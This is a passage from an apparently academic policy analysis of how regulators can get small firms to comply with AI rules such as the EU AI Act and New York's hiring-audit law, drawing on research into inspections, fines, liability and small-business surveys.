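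The number of employers that broke the audit rule could be anywhere from 373, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to none, if only the 18 with audits did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The gap between 18 audits and 13 notices is also weak evidence that employers broke the law, because they may notify candidates by email instead of on their websites. Yew and colleagues warned that European firms could escape the AI Act in a similar way by using a nominal human decision-maker, and New York's experience suggests that it would be hard to tell afterwards whether they had done so.

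Employers may be choosing which audit results to publish. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided after seeing them that the law did not apply. A bad audit gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the city's fines. For such an employer, complying means paying for the audit and risking a lawsuit over it, so a $1,500 fine is even less of a deterrent.

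Many of the 391 employers were large companies, which receive the most applications and so have the most reason to buy software that sorts them. The study therefore provides little evidence about small employers. They probably use fewer of these tools, but they also have less legal advice, and some may not know that a feature of their recruitment platform could bring them under the law. The low numbers among large companies suggest that size does not guarantee transparency when the law is vague and employers are unlikely to be caught.

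Some employers reportedly stopped using their hiring tools rather than have them audited. This is lawful and ends the risk of automated bias, along with any benefit the software provided. A missing audit can therefore be a sign that the law changed an employer's behaviour.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found 17 possible breaches. They too were working from outside the companies, so some of the 17 may have a good explanation. If all 17 are real, the department missed 16 of them.

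The auditors also found that the department relied on complaints to find offenders but had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 information line with questions about hiring software, three quarters of their calls never reached the right office, so candidates who suspected that software had rejected them would have had trouble reporting it.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 5,000 employers in the city break the law, an invented figure, and that the department checks 32 of them a year. If it recognises one breach in 17, an offender's chance of getting caught is about 0.04% a year. Even with the maximum fine for every day of a full year, the expected fine is only about $206. Raising the daily fine tenfold would increase the expected fine to about $2,060. Keeping the current daily fine but recognising every breach at the same 32 companies would increase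 it to about $3,500. Either change alone would leave the expected fine well below the assumed $10,000 cost of complying, but making both changes would raise it above that cost.

The department has since agreed to improve how it receives complaints and reviews employers. Better reviews should catch more employers that have published nothing even though the law plainly covers their tools. They will help less with employers that say a human makes the decision, because checking that claim requires seeing how the employer uses the score.

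## Experiments with fines and inspections in other fields

New York City has never inspected its employers thoroughly, so nobody can tell from its record how they would react if it did. Tax, safety and pollution agencies have checked people and firms much more closely for decades. Some chose whom to check at random, so researchers can compare the people and firms they checked with similar ones they didn't.

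### Effects on those who get checked

Denmark's tax agency drew a sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used the audits to measure evasion. Taxpayers hid about 0.3% of the income that someone else, such as an employer, also reports to the agency, and around 40% of the income that only they report.

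Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed the income that third parties report, because people had almost no room to cheat on it. Third parties report most Danish income, so total evasion was low. Danes seem to pay mostly because automated checks would detect it if they didn't.

Such a system works least well for small businesses. A plumber whose customers pay directly has mostly self-reported income. A small firm using AI is in the same position, since nobody else tells the regulator whether it supervises its hiring software. The closest equivalent to an employer's wage report would be the software vendor's usage records, but the AI Act only requires deployers to keep logs, not to submit them. The Danish letters worked, as did the UK's letters about cookie banners, but the Danish agency could carry out its threats. If Germany's 33 AI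 specialists wrote to 50,000 firms, the firms would soon learn that inspections were rare.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and number of employees. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement appeared to last at least five years.

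The study counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors make firms keep better logs, so an inspected firm can appear to have become more dangerous. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by the number of incidents firms report would have the same problem.

The firms were fairly small, with one site each and 34 employees on average, though the study left out any with fewer than ten. Levine (2012), testifying to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, said that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment, payroll and sales did not measurably change either. He estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of that comes from the estimated fall in claims.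 The rest relies on an insurer's survey in which many executives guessed that each dollar of direct cost brings another two to five dollars in indirect costs, such as lost production.

The $33,000 points to an important difference from AI. An injured worker costs the employer money, so an inspector who points out a hazard may be doing the firm a favour. When badly supervised software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer loses nothing that it would notice. It therefore has less reason of its own to fix a fault that an inspector finds, and the improvement might not last five years.

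A larger trial found a smaller effect. The federal safety agency, OSHA, used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. The same three researchers followed 13,251 of these workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery chose and by 4% at those that inspectors actually visited. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

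The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Still, a few per cent is a better guess than California's 9.4% for the effect of one routine visit. Even so, inspections may be worth the money, since each cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented.

### Effects on other firms

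Neither safety trial measured how the threat of inspection changes behaviour at firms that inspectors never visit. A regulator with few staff depends on that effect, which economists call general deterrence.

The best-known evidence comes from *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), a study of 217 large American paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its water pollution every month, and an employee who falsified a report could go to jail. Inspectors visited about once a year. Over the nine years, the authorities recorded 423 violations and issued 24 fines averaging $48,000. There was about one fine for every 18 violations, so the expected fine for a violation was only about $2,700.

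In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the state was about 64% lower than it would otherwise have been, and in the second year it was 27% lower. The fined mill improved hardly more than other mills in the state. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill, but there were only 44, too few to rule out a modest effect. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier research on American steel mills, which found that non-monetary action improved compliance at the plant concerned.

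Regulators did not choose whom to fine at random, so mills fined after an unusually bad spell might have improved anyway. The timing makes this less likely, because such spells faded within about three months, while the average fine arrived more than five months after the violation. A more serious limitation is that only eight of the 23 authorities issued any fines, so the estimate depends on a few states in a single industry.

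In Shimshack and Ward's estimates, whether a regulator issued a fine mattered more than the fine's size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by a further 0.11%. A $4,800 fine would therefore have had most of the effect of a $48,000 one, though this follows partly from their equation, which assumes that each additional dollar matters less than the last. If the same is true of AI, a regulator that regularly fines small firms a few thousand euros would deter more than one with a high maximum fine that it never uses.

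Higher maximum penalties do seem to have some effect. Shimshack and Ward describe a study by Stafford in which violations of American hazardous waste rules fell after the government raised the maximum penalty. Stafford had no data on actual fines, so the drop may reflect tougher enforcement at the same time. *Certainty of Punishment*, which examines environmental enforcement, reports that laboratory experiments also suggest severity matters more than the chance of punishment, the opposite of what crime statistics show.

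OSHA's press releases provide a cleaner test. From 2009 the agency's regional offices began to issue one whenever a workplace's penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but the first was far more likely to appear in the local paper. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each of them. (He is a different Johnson from the reviewer of the privacy research.)

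After a press release about one firm, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of that firm had 73% fewer violations than they would have had otherwise. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. The estimate is imprecise, and the figures in Johnson's online appendix are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to no violations at all. The effect was weaker across wider areas, at about 30% within 50 kilometres, but it did not clearly fade over three years. Violations also fell for rules that the publicised firm had not broken, so other employers weren't simply learning which rules OSHA cared about.

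A press release had no effect in counties where few inspected workplaces had unions, or in "right-to-work" states, where unions cannot make workers pay fees as a condition of employment. Effects were larger where the main newspaper was a small one, which was more likely to run the story. The most likely explanation, given in the American Economic Association's article about the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity strengthens workers who can already make demands.

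That is a poor sign for small deployers, because a five-person recruitment agency has no union and its rejected applicants have never met one another. Call-centre staff would be in a better position to object than those applicants if they learned from the news that a competitor had secretly scored its employees' emotions.

In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) review mostly American evidence and conclude that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the targeted firm and at others, and also cuts pollution. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, an earlier review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007) wrote that the effect on other firms seems to fade with time and to be limited in reach, though he considered neither point proven.

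*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 usable studies of corporate offences of every kind, from price-fixing to unsafe factories. It sorted them into 40 possible combinations of legal measure, research design and unit studied (individuals, firms or places), but only 19 had enough data to calculate an average effect. Most of those averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and in some the offending got worse. Older studies and those with weaker designs found larger effects.

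Two years later, largely the same team pooled 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). This time, they found that regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, significantly deterred companies when used alone, though not in every type of study. Fines and other punishments had no significant effect on companies by themselves.

Differences in how visible the offences are may explain these results. Paper mills report their pollution every month, so researchers can see changes in behaviour, and mills know that the regulator can see them too. Nobody has a monthly count of price-fixing or bribery, and a fine for a hidden offence may mainly lead other firms to hide theirs better. Breaches by AI deployers are closer to bribery than to pollution in this respect, so I expect general deterrence to be weaker for them than for the mills.

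### Moving the risk to firms with little to lose

Fines and lawsuits can also give a large company a reason to hand dangerous work to a small one that could not pay for an accident, a consequence of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. In 1990 the economists Ringleb and Wiggins compared American industries in which workers faced long-term hazards, such as exposure to carcinogens, with safer ones. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

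Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, cites their work as evidence that large firms deliberately buy risky inputs from small suppliers with few assets. The 20% figure depends on the assumption that hazardous and safe industries would otherwise have developed alike, which is hard to check because the economy was changing so rapidly during that period.

In oil shipping, the 1990 US Oil Pollution Act in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) collects press reports of what followed. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in their own ships, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil at sea, and so carry the risk, for ten cents a barrel or more. The share of ocean-going tankers in the US trade owned by single-ship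 companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, but the law can't explain the whole rise because most of those years came before it.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides stronger evidence. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some lower courts had already applied a similar rule and others had been stricter with parents, so the ruling changed the law for only some subsidiaries. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with the rest. Those subsidiaries invested less in pollution control and did not appear to be producing more.

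The subsidiaries remained liable throughout, so the increase in emissions came entirely from removing the threat of liability for their richer parent companies. The increase was fairly small, which suggests that other factors, such as permits and inspections, were mostly responsible for keeping emissions down.

The AI Act's caps create a similar opening. Suppose a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion uses AI to rank job applicants. It could be fined up to €60 million for failing to supervise the system. If it instead hires an independent agency with a turnover of €2 million to rank them, the agency could be fined at most €60,000. A subsidiary of the retailer would not get that lower maximum. The retailer could still count as a deployer if the agency runs the system on its behalf and under its authority, but that is harder to argue if the agency uses its own software and sends the retailer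 a shortlist.

Pommey's model suggests that when a contractor might be unable to pay, a regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should put the whole penalty on the client, because the contractor takes less care as its share of the total penalty rises. The model assumes that the client has most of the bargaining power, as a large retailer would with a small agency.

### Lawsuits over fingerprints in Illinois

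Illinois lets private citizens enforce its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which forbids most private companies to collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans without written notice and consent. Anyone whose data a company takes unlawfully can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees. The amounts don't depend on the company's size. The law applies to many small users of AI, such as a gym that admits members by face recognition.

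Hardly anyone sued in the law's first seven years. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the amusement park company Six Flags, that people can sue without having suffered any harm beyond the violation itself. A wave of lawsuits followed, many of them against ordinary employers whose staff clocked in by fingerprint.

A customer sued one tanning salon in the Chicago suburbs over scans of her fingerprints. In 2021 the court ruled that the salon's business insurance required the insurer to defend it. Shavell hoped that insurers would monitor small firms' conduct, but since the ruling they have instead excluded such claims from many policies.

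In 2023 the court held that a company commits a new violation with every scan. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, said this could cost it more than $17 billion for about 9,500 employees. In the same month the court gave people five years to sue. An employer with 20 staff who each scan a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, would collect 50,000 scans in five years and could owe $50 million for negligence alone, although judges could award less.

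In August 2024, Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act so that a person can recover damages only once for repeated scans by the same method, and an electronic signature counts as written consent. An employer with 20 staff now risks $20,000 in damages for negligence or $100,000 for recklessness, plus legal fees. If the employer has only $300,000 in assets, the amendment reduced the most it could lose in damages for negligence from $300,000 to $20,000.

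That is a bigger cut than the AI Act's cap makes for the example firm, yet it barely changes the employer's decision. If consent forms cost the employer $200 a year, the probability of a lawsuit at which compliance breaks even rises from 0.07% to 1%, and one resentful ex-employee is enough to push the actual probability above 1%. A cap does little to weaken deterrence when compliance is this cheap, but supervising a high-risk hiring system can cost a hundred times as much.

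The amendment probably changed lawyers' incentives more than employers'. A lawyer who takes a third of the damages would earn about $6,700 from the firm with 20 staff but $333,000 from one with 1,000, so suing small firms has become less attractive unless the court awards generous fees. Federal judges in Illinois soon disagreed about whether the new limit applied to lawsuits already under way. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee, close to what the amended law would have allowed for negligence.

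A fall in lawsuits could mean that more employers now ask for consent or that fewer lawyers check whether they do, so it does not show whether compliance has improved or worsened. The effect of the 2019 ruling on compliance is also unclear, because the ruling applied to the whole state at once and left no comparison group. The clearest reactions came from large companies such as Sony, which declined to sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois.

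The GDPR gives European applicants and employees a right to compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must show actual damage as well as a violation. The AI Act gives them no right to damages. A rejected applicant would therefore have to prove both that nobody supervised the software and that this caused a loss.

### Which conditions small AI deployers share

The agencies with the strongest results had advantages that an AI regulator lacks.

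| Setting | Does someone have a list of those bound by the rule? | How often does an official check? | Who else can see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mills | Yes, from discharge permits | About once a year | The mill reports its own figures monthly |
| Danish taxpayers | Yes, the tax register | Rarely, except in the experiment | Employers and banks, for most income |
| Hazardous workplaces | Yes, by industry or injury rate | By lottery or after a complaint | Injured workers and insurers |
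| Illinois fingerprint clocks | No | Hardly ever | Every employee |
| Small AI deployers in the EU | No, unless they are public bodies | Hardly ever | Often nobody |

The gap is widest in the frequency of fines. Regulators issued 24 fines in nine years among 217 mills, equivalent to about 1.2% of mills a year and roughly 170 times the rate at which European regulators fined businesses under GDPR in 2025. Each authority also oversaw only about nine mills, so a fine always hit someone the others knew. If a country had 10,000 small firms using AI to hire people, its regulator would have to issue about 120 fines a year to match the mills' rate. Expecting one well-publicised AI Act fine to cut violations by two thirds means assuming that a hairdresser in Porto will react to a fine on a lender in Lisbon as one mill reacted to a fine on another.

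A regulator could recreate that closeness by concentrating on one trade at a time. Suppose it spent a year on recruitment agencies in a single region, inspected 50 of them and fined six. The trade association and the local press would have fines to report, and every agency in the region would know somebody who had been inspected. Neither experiment tested this approach directly, but it fits the finding that press releases worked best on nearby firms in the same sector. The regulator would leave every other trade unchecked that year.

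Repeated checks are harder to arrange for small AI deployers than for the mills. The mills stayed in place for decades, so a regulator could return, and Harrington's system of watch lists depends on return visits. Small firms close, change their names and switch software. A recruiter that an inspector warned in March may be using a different product by September, and its duties will differ if the new product counts as high-risk and the old one did not.

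A list of addresses is the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. A regulator could ask companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software for their customer lists. It could then write to every customer, as the British regulator did to websites, and choose some at random for inspection. Choosing at random would cost nothing extra and would provide the first experimental evidence on small deployers. The list would omit firms that adapted a general chatbot or an open-weight model for hiring or credit scoring, because no vendor would have recorded that use.

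Whether other firms hear about a penalty depends on how the regulator publicizes it. OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications. If AI regulators publish as few of their decisions as many European data protection authorities do, then when a small firm is fined, only that firm will learn from it.

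## What small firms say about why they comply

Even a well-publicised fine deters other small firms only if their owners know the rule and think it applies to them. The break-even formula assumes that they do, and that they have some idea of the odds of being fined. Surveys and interviews can test both assumptions, though they rely on people being honest about breaking the law.

A firm can break a rule out of ignorance, inability or calculation. The owner of a four-person recruitment agency that ranks CVs with a chatbot may not know that the AI Act covers this use, or may know but lack the time, money or skill to comply. The owner may also know the rule and be able to follow it, but decide that complying isn't worth the cost. Only an owner who makes this calculation behaves as Becker's theory describes, and only that owner would respond directly to a higher fine.

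### How much small firms know

In June 2025 the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK) asked 651 self-employed people and SMEs about the AI Act. The online questionnaire also covered other subjects, which helps because a survey about a single law mostly attracts people who already care about it. According to KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, half of the respondents did not know the law and 7% were well informed. Four in ten could not say whether it would affect them, although three in ten already used tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

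Only 2–3% were preparing for the Act, but this does not measure compliance, because most deployer duties had not started and, as KVK notes, a small business using generative AI usually has only minor obligations. A bakery that drafts its newsletter with ChatGPT has very little to prepare. Firms that use AI to hire or to score borrowers are more worrying, and the published figures do not separate them from firms like the bakery.

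German SMEs also seem to know the AI Act less well than GDPR. *The SME Compliance Paradox* (Amberg, 2025) reports average scores of 56 out of 100 for awareness of the AI Act and 82 for familiarity with GDPR. Amberg, who works for an IT supplier, is summarizing a study by Joswig and Kurz and doesn't give its sample size or questions, so the order of the two scores is more reliable than the numbers.

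Firms have had much longer to learn about GDPR. *Flitspeiling mkb-ondernemers* (de Jong and Klöne, 2025) reports a survey, commissioned by the Dutch economy ministry, of 682 owners, managers and other decision-makers in firms with up to 250 staff. The research company Motivaction drew the sample from its own panel in June 2025. The survey left out the self-employed, who make up a large part of the smallest deployers. Seven years after GDPR took effect, 34% said they knew well what it involves and 43% knew roughly. The other 23% knew only the name or had never heard of it.

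Those answers are self-assessments, but de Jong and Klöne also showed respondents a list of nine GDPR duties. People who said their firm complied fully or largely had never heard of, or knew only by name, an average of 2.4 of the nine, compared with 4.9 among people who reported weaker compliance or none. Some of the duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, bind only certain firms, so not knowing them may do no harm. But for six of the nine duties, people at firms with up to 25 staff were more likely than people at bigger firms to have never heard of the duty, yet they rated their firms' compliance no lower. Self-rated compliance therefore seems to reflect how confident people are as much as what their firms do.

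In a 2019 survey of small businesses in Spain, the United Kingdom, France and Ireland, about half of the respondents were "not completely sure" that they met two GDPR requirements: describing their use of data in plain language, and identifying a lawful basis for it (GDPR.eu, *Millions of small businesses aren't GDPR compliant, our survey finds*, 2019). In April 2026, *EU Research* (2026), a page by GDPRWise, which sells compliance software, was still presenting the survey as a finding that half of Europe's small businesses do not fully understand GDPR. The page gave the sample as 716 small-business leaders and said the cause was lack of knowledge, not unwillingness.

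That half would also include owners who were fairly confident of complying. Far fewer admitted outright that they did not comply. Statista's *Share of European small businesses compliant with the General Data Protection Regulation* puts the figure at about 15% for plain language and 10% for the lawful basis. GDPR.eu found widespread confusion about security tools, but it does not claim in its summary that ignorance explains non-compliance better than unwillingness does.

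### Firms that know the rule and still do not follow it

*Report on the SME experience of the GDPR* (Barnard-Wills, Cochrane and colleagues, 2019), from the EU-funded STAR II project, concluded that awareness of the law "might be less of a problem than 'capacity'". About half of the 11 SMEs interviewed in person had done nothing to prepare for it. Firms commonly struggled to work out what had to change, design new procedures and get staff to see the point. One interviewee complained that regulators write guidance for companies with specialists, not for people who do the paperwork at the kitchen table after a day in the field.

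The evidence behind this is thin. The team approached 96 trade associations and interviewed 22, presumably the more interested ones. These associations lobby for relief, so they have a reason to describe their members as overburdened. Between 52 and 60 people completed the online survey, which a Danish association helped distribute. Of those respondents, 57% had contacted their data protection authority, compared with one in ten of the firms interviewed in person, so the online group was unusually engaged.

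*Data Protection Authorities and their Awareness-raising Duties under the GDPR* (Cochrane, Jasmontaite-Zaniewicz and Barnard-Wills, 2020) added interviews with 18 regulators and found that the regulators and the associations disagreed about the help on offer. Every regulator ran a helpline or help desk, but the associations said that regulators were hard to reach and gave vague answers. One regulator deliberately gave only general answers because specific advice might suggest that there was only one lawful solution.

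Other new EU laws have met the same obstacles. In February and March 2026, ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 194 organisations about the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Of these, 66% had already heard of the law, according to GRC Report's *EU Cybersecurity Survey Finds SMEs Aware of Cyber Resilience Act but Ill-Prepared*. According to Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, more than 70% wanted practical help such as templates, and they named budget, staff and time as the main barriers. Because the survey was only about this law, it probably drew firms that were already paying attention to it.

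A firm that says "we can't afford it" may lack the money, or it may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. In the Dutch survey, about half of the respondents said that GDPR costs a lot of time or money, but 57% could not estimate what their firm paid outside advisers each year. More than half of the firms that GDPR.eu surveyed in 2019 said they had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance, and most did not expect the law to slow their growth.

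The difference between being unable to comply and choosing not to matters more for AI than for data protection. Nearly every business has customers or staff, so it can't avoid GDPR by giving up personal data. A deployer that can't afford to supervise its hiring software can usually stop using it and read the CVs itself. If it knows the rule and keeps using the software, it has made a calculation, even though it can't afford to comply while using it. Surveys about GDPR therefore probably overstate how often inability would excuse a breach of the AI Act.

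### What owners think the odds are

De Jong and Klöne asked respondents how likely the Dutch data protection authority was to impose a corrective measure, such as a fine, if their company broke the rules. The answers varied with company size.

| Perceived chance of a measure | All 682 respondents | Firms with up to 25 staff | Firms with 101–250 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or very small | 48% | 57% | Not published |
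| Large or very large | 17% | Not published | 25% |

The 17% almost certainly overestimated their risk of being fined. The Dutch authority issued only four fines in all of 2025, although the question also covered milder measures. The smallest firms were more realistic, which is bad for deterrence, because even an exaggerated fear of penalties makes a firm comply.

The question can't show which firms would find it cheaper to break the rule. An owner who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at one in 14,000 could both tick "very small". For the example firm, with €300,000 to lose and a compliance cost of €10,000, complying is worthwhile only if the owner believes the risk is 5%. At the AI Act's €60,000 cap, complying isn't worthwhile under either belief.

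In 2019, small firms differed on whether they feared fines. Some of GDPR.eu's respondents thought regulators wouldn't bother to penalise small businesses, but many more named fear of fines as their main reason for complying. One said small firms were "the easy hits" because big companies can afford lawyers. In that year's STAR II interviews, some firms believed they were "below the radar", and some associations said the absence of fines on SMEs encouraged this belief.

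Fear of fines can lead some small firms to comply while others feel invisible and have less reason to act. GDPR.eu surveyed people who ran small firms or supervised their compliance. It recorded fear as a reason for complying, so that answer came mostly from firms that had taken some action. The associations in the STAR II study suggested that news of fines was a good way to get members' attention, and a review draft of the project's report, *SMEs and the GDPR*, adds that a fine on an SME would catch the attention of other SMEs. Fines on multinationals can have the opposite effect, by confirming the belief that only multinationals get fined.

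By 2025 the main reasons Dutch firms gave for complying were protecting the right to privacy, keeping customers' trust and being compliant. Smaller firms attached less importance to all three. Only half of firms with up to 25 staff supported GDPR, compared with 70% of those with more than 100, and 9% saw any benefit in it for their business, compared with 35%. The smallest firms in the survey also knew less about the law and feared it less.

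### What professionals inside larger companies report

The privacy group noyb asked more than 1,000 data protection professionals, most of them at large companies, what changes their employers' behaviour. In its *DPO survey* (2024), 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would influence decision-makers to comply more, 61.5% said the same of a fine on another organisation, and 52% said the same of another company's loss of reputation. By contrast, 46% said the European Data Protection Board's guidelines were not influential.

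noyb, which litigates for stricter enforcement and had brought more than 800 cases by then, used the results to call for high, public fines. Its respondents have an interest too, since a fine on a competitor strengthens a privacy officer's case for a bigger budget. The 61.5% also looks high beside the British cookie campaign, in which publicity about the first warnings failed to move many other popular sites. Saying that a fine elsewhere influences a company is easier than rebuilding a website because of one.

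The best-known result is that 74% of respondents thought an on-site inspection of an average company handling user data would find "relevant violations". They were judging other companies, which made it easier to be honest, but their answers were only impressions. A "relevant" violation could be anything from a missing contract to the secret sale of customer records. Since 59% also believed that most companies mostly complied with GDPR's core rules, many must have pictured a company with a few faults.

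The answers about pressure inside the company are more informative for the theory. Sales and marketing staff had pushed 46% of the respondents to limit compliance, and senior managers had pushed 32%. Those companies had someone who knew the rule and was paid to apply it, and colleagues resisted for business reasons, which is much closer to calculation than to ignorance.

noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* points the same way. noyb advertised this second survey on social media and in its newsletter in July 2025 and received 1,190 responses. It kept 510, after dropping people who had skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies GDPR did not cover. Most worked in organisations with at least 500 staff. Of those employed by companies that decide how to use personal data, 82% said that risk assessments arrive at a predefined result. A manager who has already chosen a system,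 in other words, gets an assessment that approves it. Self-assessments under the AI Act could go the same way.

Small firms rarely have anyone in the position of noyb's respondents. In the Dutch survey, 76% of firms with up to 25 staff had no data protection officer, either employed or hired. In a five-person agency, the owner handles sales, management and compliance, so there is no internal argument for an outsider to hear about. noyb's surveys are good evidence that informed companies weigh compliance against profit, but weak evidence of how often small deployers do.

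### Checking answers against inspectors' records

Australian nursing homes provide a better test because managers' answers can be checked against official records. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compares interviews with 410 chief executives of these small organisations to their officially recorded compliance. The model predicts better compliance from managers who think that inspectors are likely to detect a breach, that punishment is likely to follow, and that it will be severe.

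Belief in detection had some of the predicted effect, but beliefs about the likelihood and severity of punishment had none. Deterrence worked no better on owners than on employed managers, on profit-making homes than on charities, or where complying was cheap. Makkai and Braithwaite studied the question again in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), using data on homes inspected between 1988 and 1990, and again found that deterrence theory generally explained little about who complied.

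This result suggests that the size of the penalty matters little to managers, which is awkward for anyone who blames capped fines for non-compliance. But the regulator had only a narrow range of sanctions, so managers may have had little reason to differ in how severe they thought the penalties were. Nobody in the study faced a maximum penalty 250 times higher than a neighbour's. Inspectors also visited these homes, whereas a small AI deployer may never meet one. Detection mattered even in a closely inspected trade, which gives an AI regulator a reason to spend on visits before it asks for higher fines.

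### Why few owners admit to calculating

Owners who break a rule may find it comfortable to say that they didn't know about it or couldn't comply, since they can then treat the breach as an accident or blame the lawmaker. Owners who say they expected not to be caught are admitting to an intentional breach, which can bring a higher fine. A promise of anonymity may not reassure them if the questionnaire is for a ministry.

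People also misreport without meaning to. About two thirds of GDPR.eu's respondents said they used end-to-end encrypted email, but only about 9% of those could name a service that provides it. Professionals in noyb's second survey claimed more hours of GDPR work than there are in a working week. If people get their software and their hours wrong, they may get their motives wrong too. For example, an owner who puts off reading the AI Act because no competitor has been fined has judged a fine unlikely, but would probably say they were busy.

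One association told the STAR II researchers that some firms "close their eyes to it and hope for the best". This ignorance can be a calculated choice, because an owner may suspect that reading the law would take a day, could reveal a €10,000 bill, and would turn an innocent mistake into a deliberate one.

A well-designed survey could reduce owners' embarrassment about admitting violations. Each owner could privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether the firm has knowingly broken the rule. A "yes" then doesn't prove that a particular firm broke it. If 60% say yes, 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of firms have knowingly broken the rule. This works only if owners trust that the coin toss protects them and follow the instructions.

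### A different remedy for each cause

| Cause | Remedy | Likely effect of a higher maximum fine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Letters, notices inside the software, briefings by trade associations | None until the owner hears of it |
| Inability | Templates, clearer rules, tools that do most of the work | Some firms give up the AI tool |
| Calculation | More inspections, stop orders, a larger possible loss | Some firms comply, if the chance of detection is high enough |

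Information has to reach the owner. Cochrane and colleagues describe regulators' usual approach to guidance as "we publish it, you find it", and recommend working through trade associations, which already have mailing lists. An AI vendor could do better still by showing a notice when a customer starts uploading CVs, which is when the duty arises. The notice would not reach an owner who runs an open-weight model on the office computer.

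Spain's data protection authority offers a free online tool called Facilita for firms that lack capacity. It asks a business questions to confirm that its use of data is low-risk, then fills in the minimum documents with the firm's details. A similar tool for Article 26 could produce a notice to applicants and a schedule for keeping logs, but it couldn't do the supervising. Clearer rules would also help. In noyb's second survey, 91.1% of professionals favoured a list of clearly prohibited uses of data and 83.3% a list of clearly permitted ones. Large companies can use vague wording to their advantage, while smaller ones pay for advice on what it means.

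A regulator could measure the three causes by addressing them one at a time. It might divide 4,000 recruitment agencies at random into four equal groups. The first would get nothing, the second a letter explaining the rule, the third the letter and a set of templates, and the fourth all of that plus the date of an inspection. If the compliance rates in the four groups were then 10%, 30%, 40% and 75%, the letter would account for 20 percentage points, the templates for 10 and the threat of inspection for 35. The British cookie letters combined an explanation with a threat, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

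The proportions will also shift with time. Half of the Dutch entrepreneurs did not know the AI Act in 2025, so a higher fine could not have influenced them. After seven years of GDPR, only 6% of the Dutch firms surveyed had never heard of it. As the AI Act becomes equally familiar, fewer breaches will be accidental, and the level of the cap will matter to more of the firms still in breach. It already matters for the 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes, because a deployer who sets out to make such pictures is not breaking the law for lack of an explanatory letter or a template.

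## Small companies punished over powerful AI systems

Sellers of fake nude pictures know what their product does, so confusion about the law can't explain how they react to a regulator. Individual cases show these reactions step by step, including whether any money was paid, but not how common each reaction is. They cover only companies that were caught, which leaves out firms that nobody noticed and firms that read the rule and obeyed it. Reporters also write more about notorious companies than ordinary ones, which is why no badly supervised recruitment agency appears below.

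Most of the companies that do appear run an AI service under their own name. The AI Act would usually class them as providers, not deployers, but finding a small company and making it pay is about equally hard either way.

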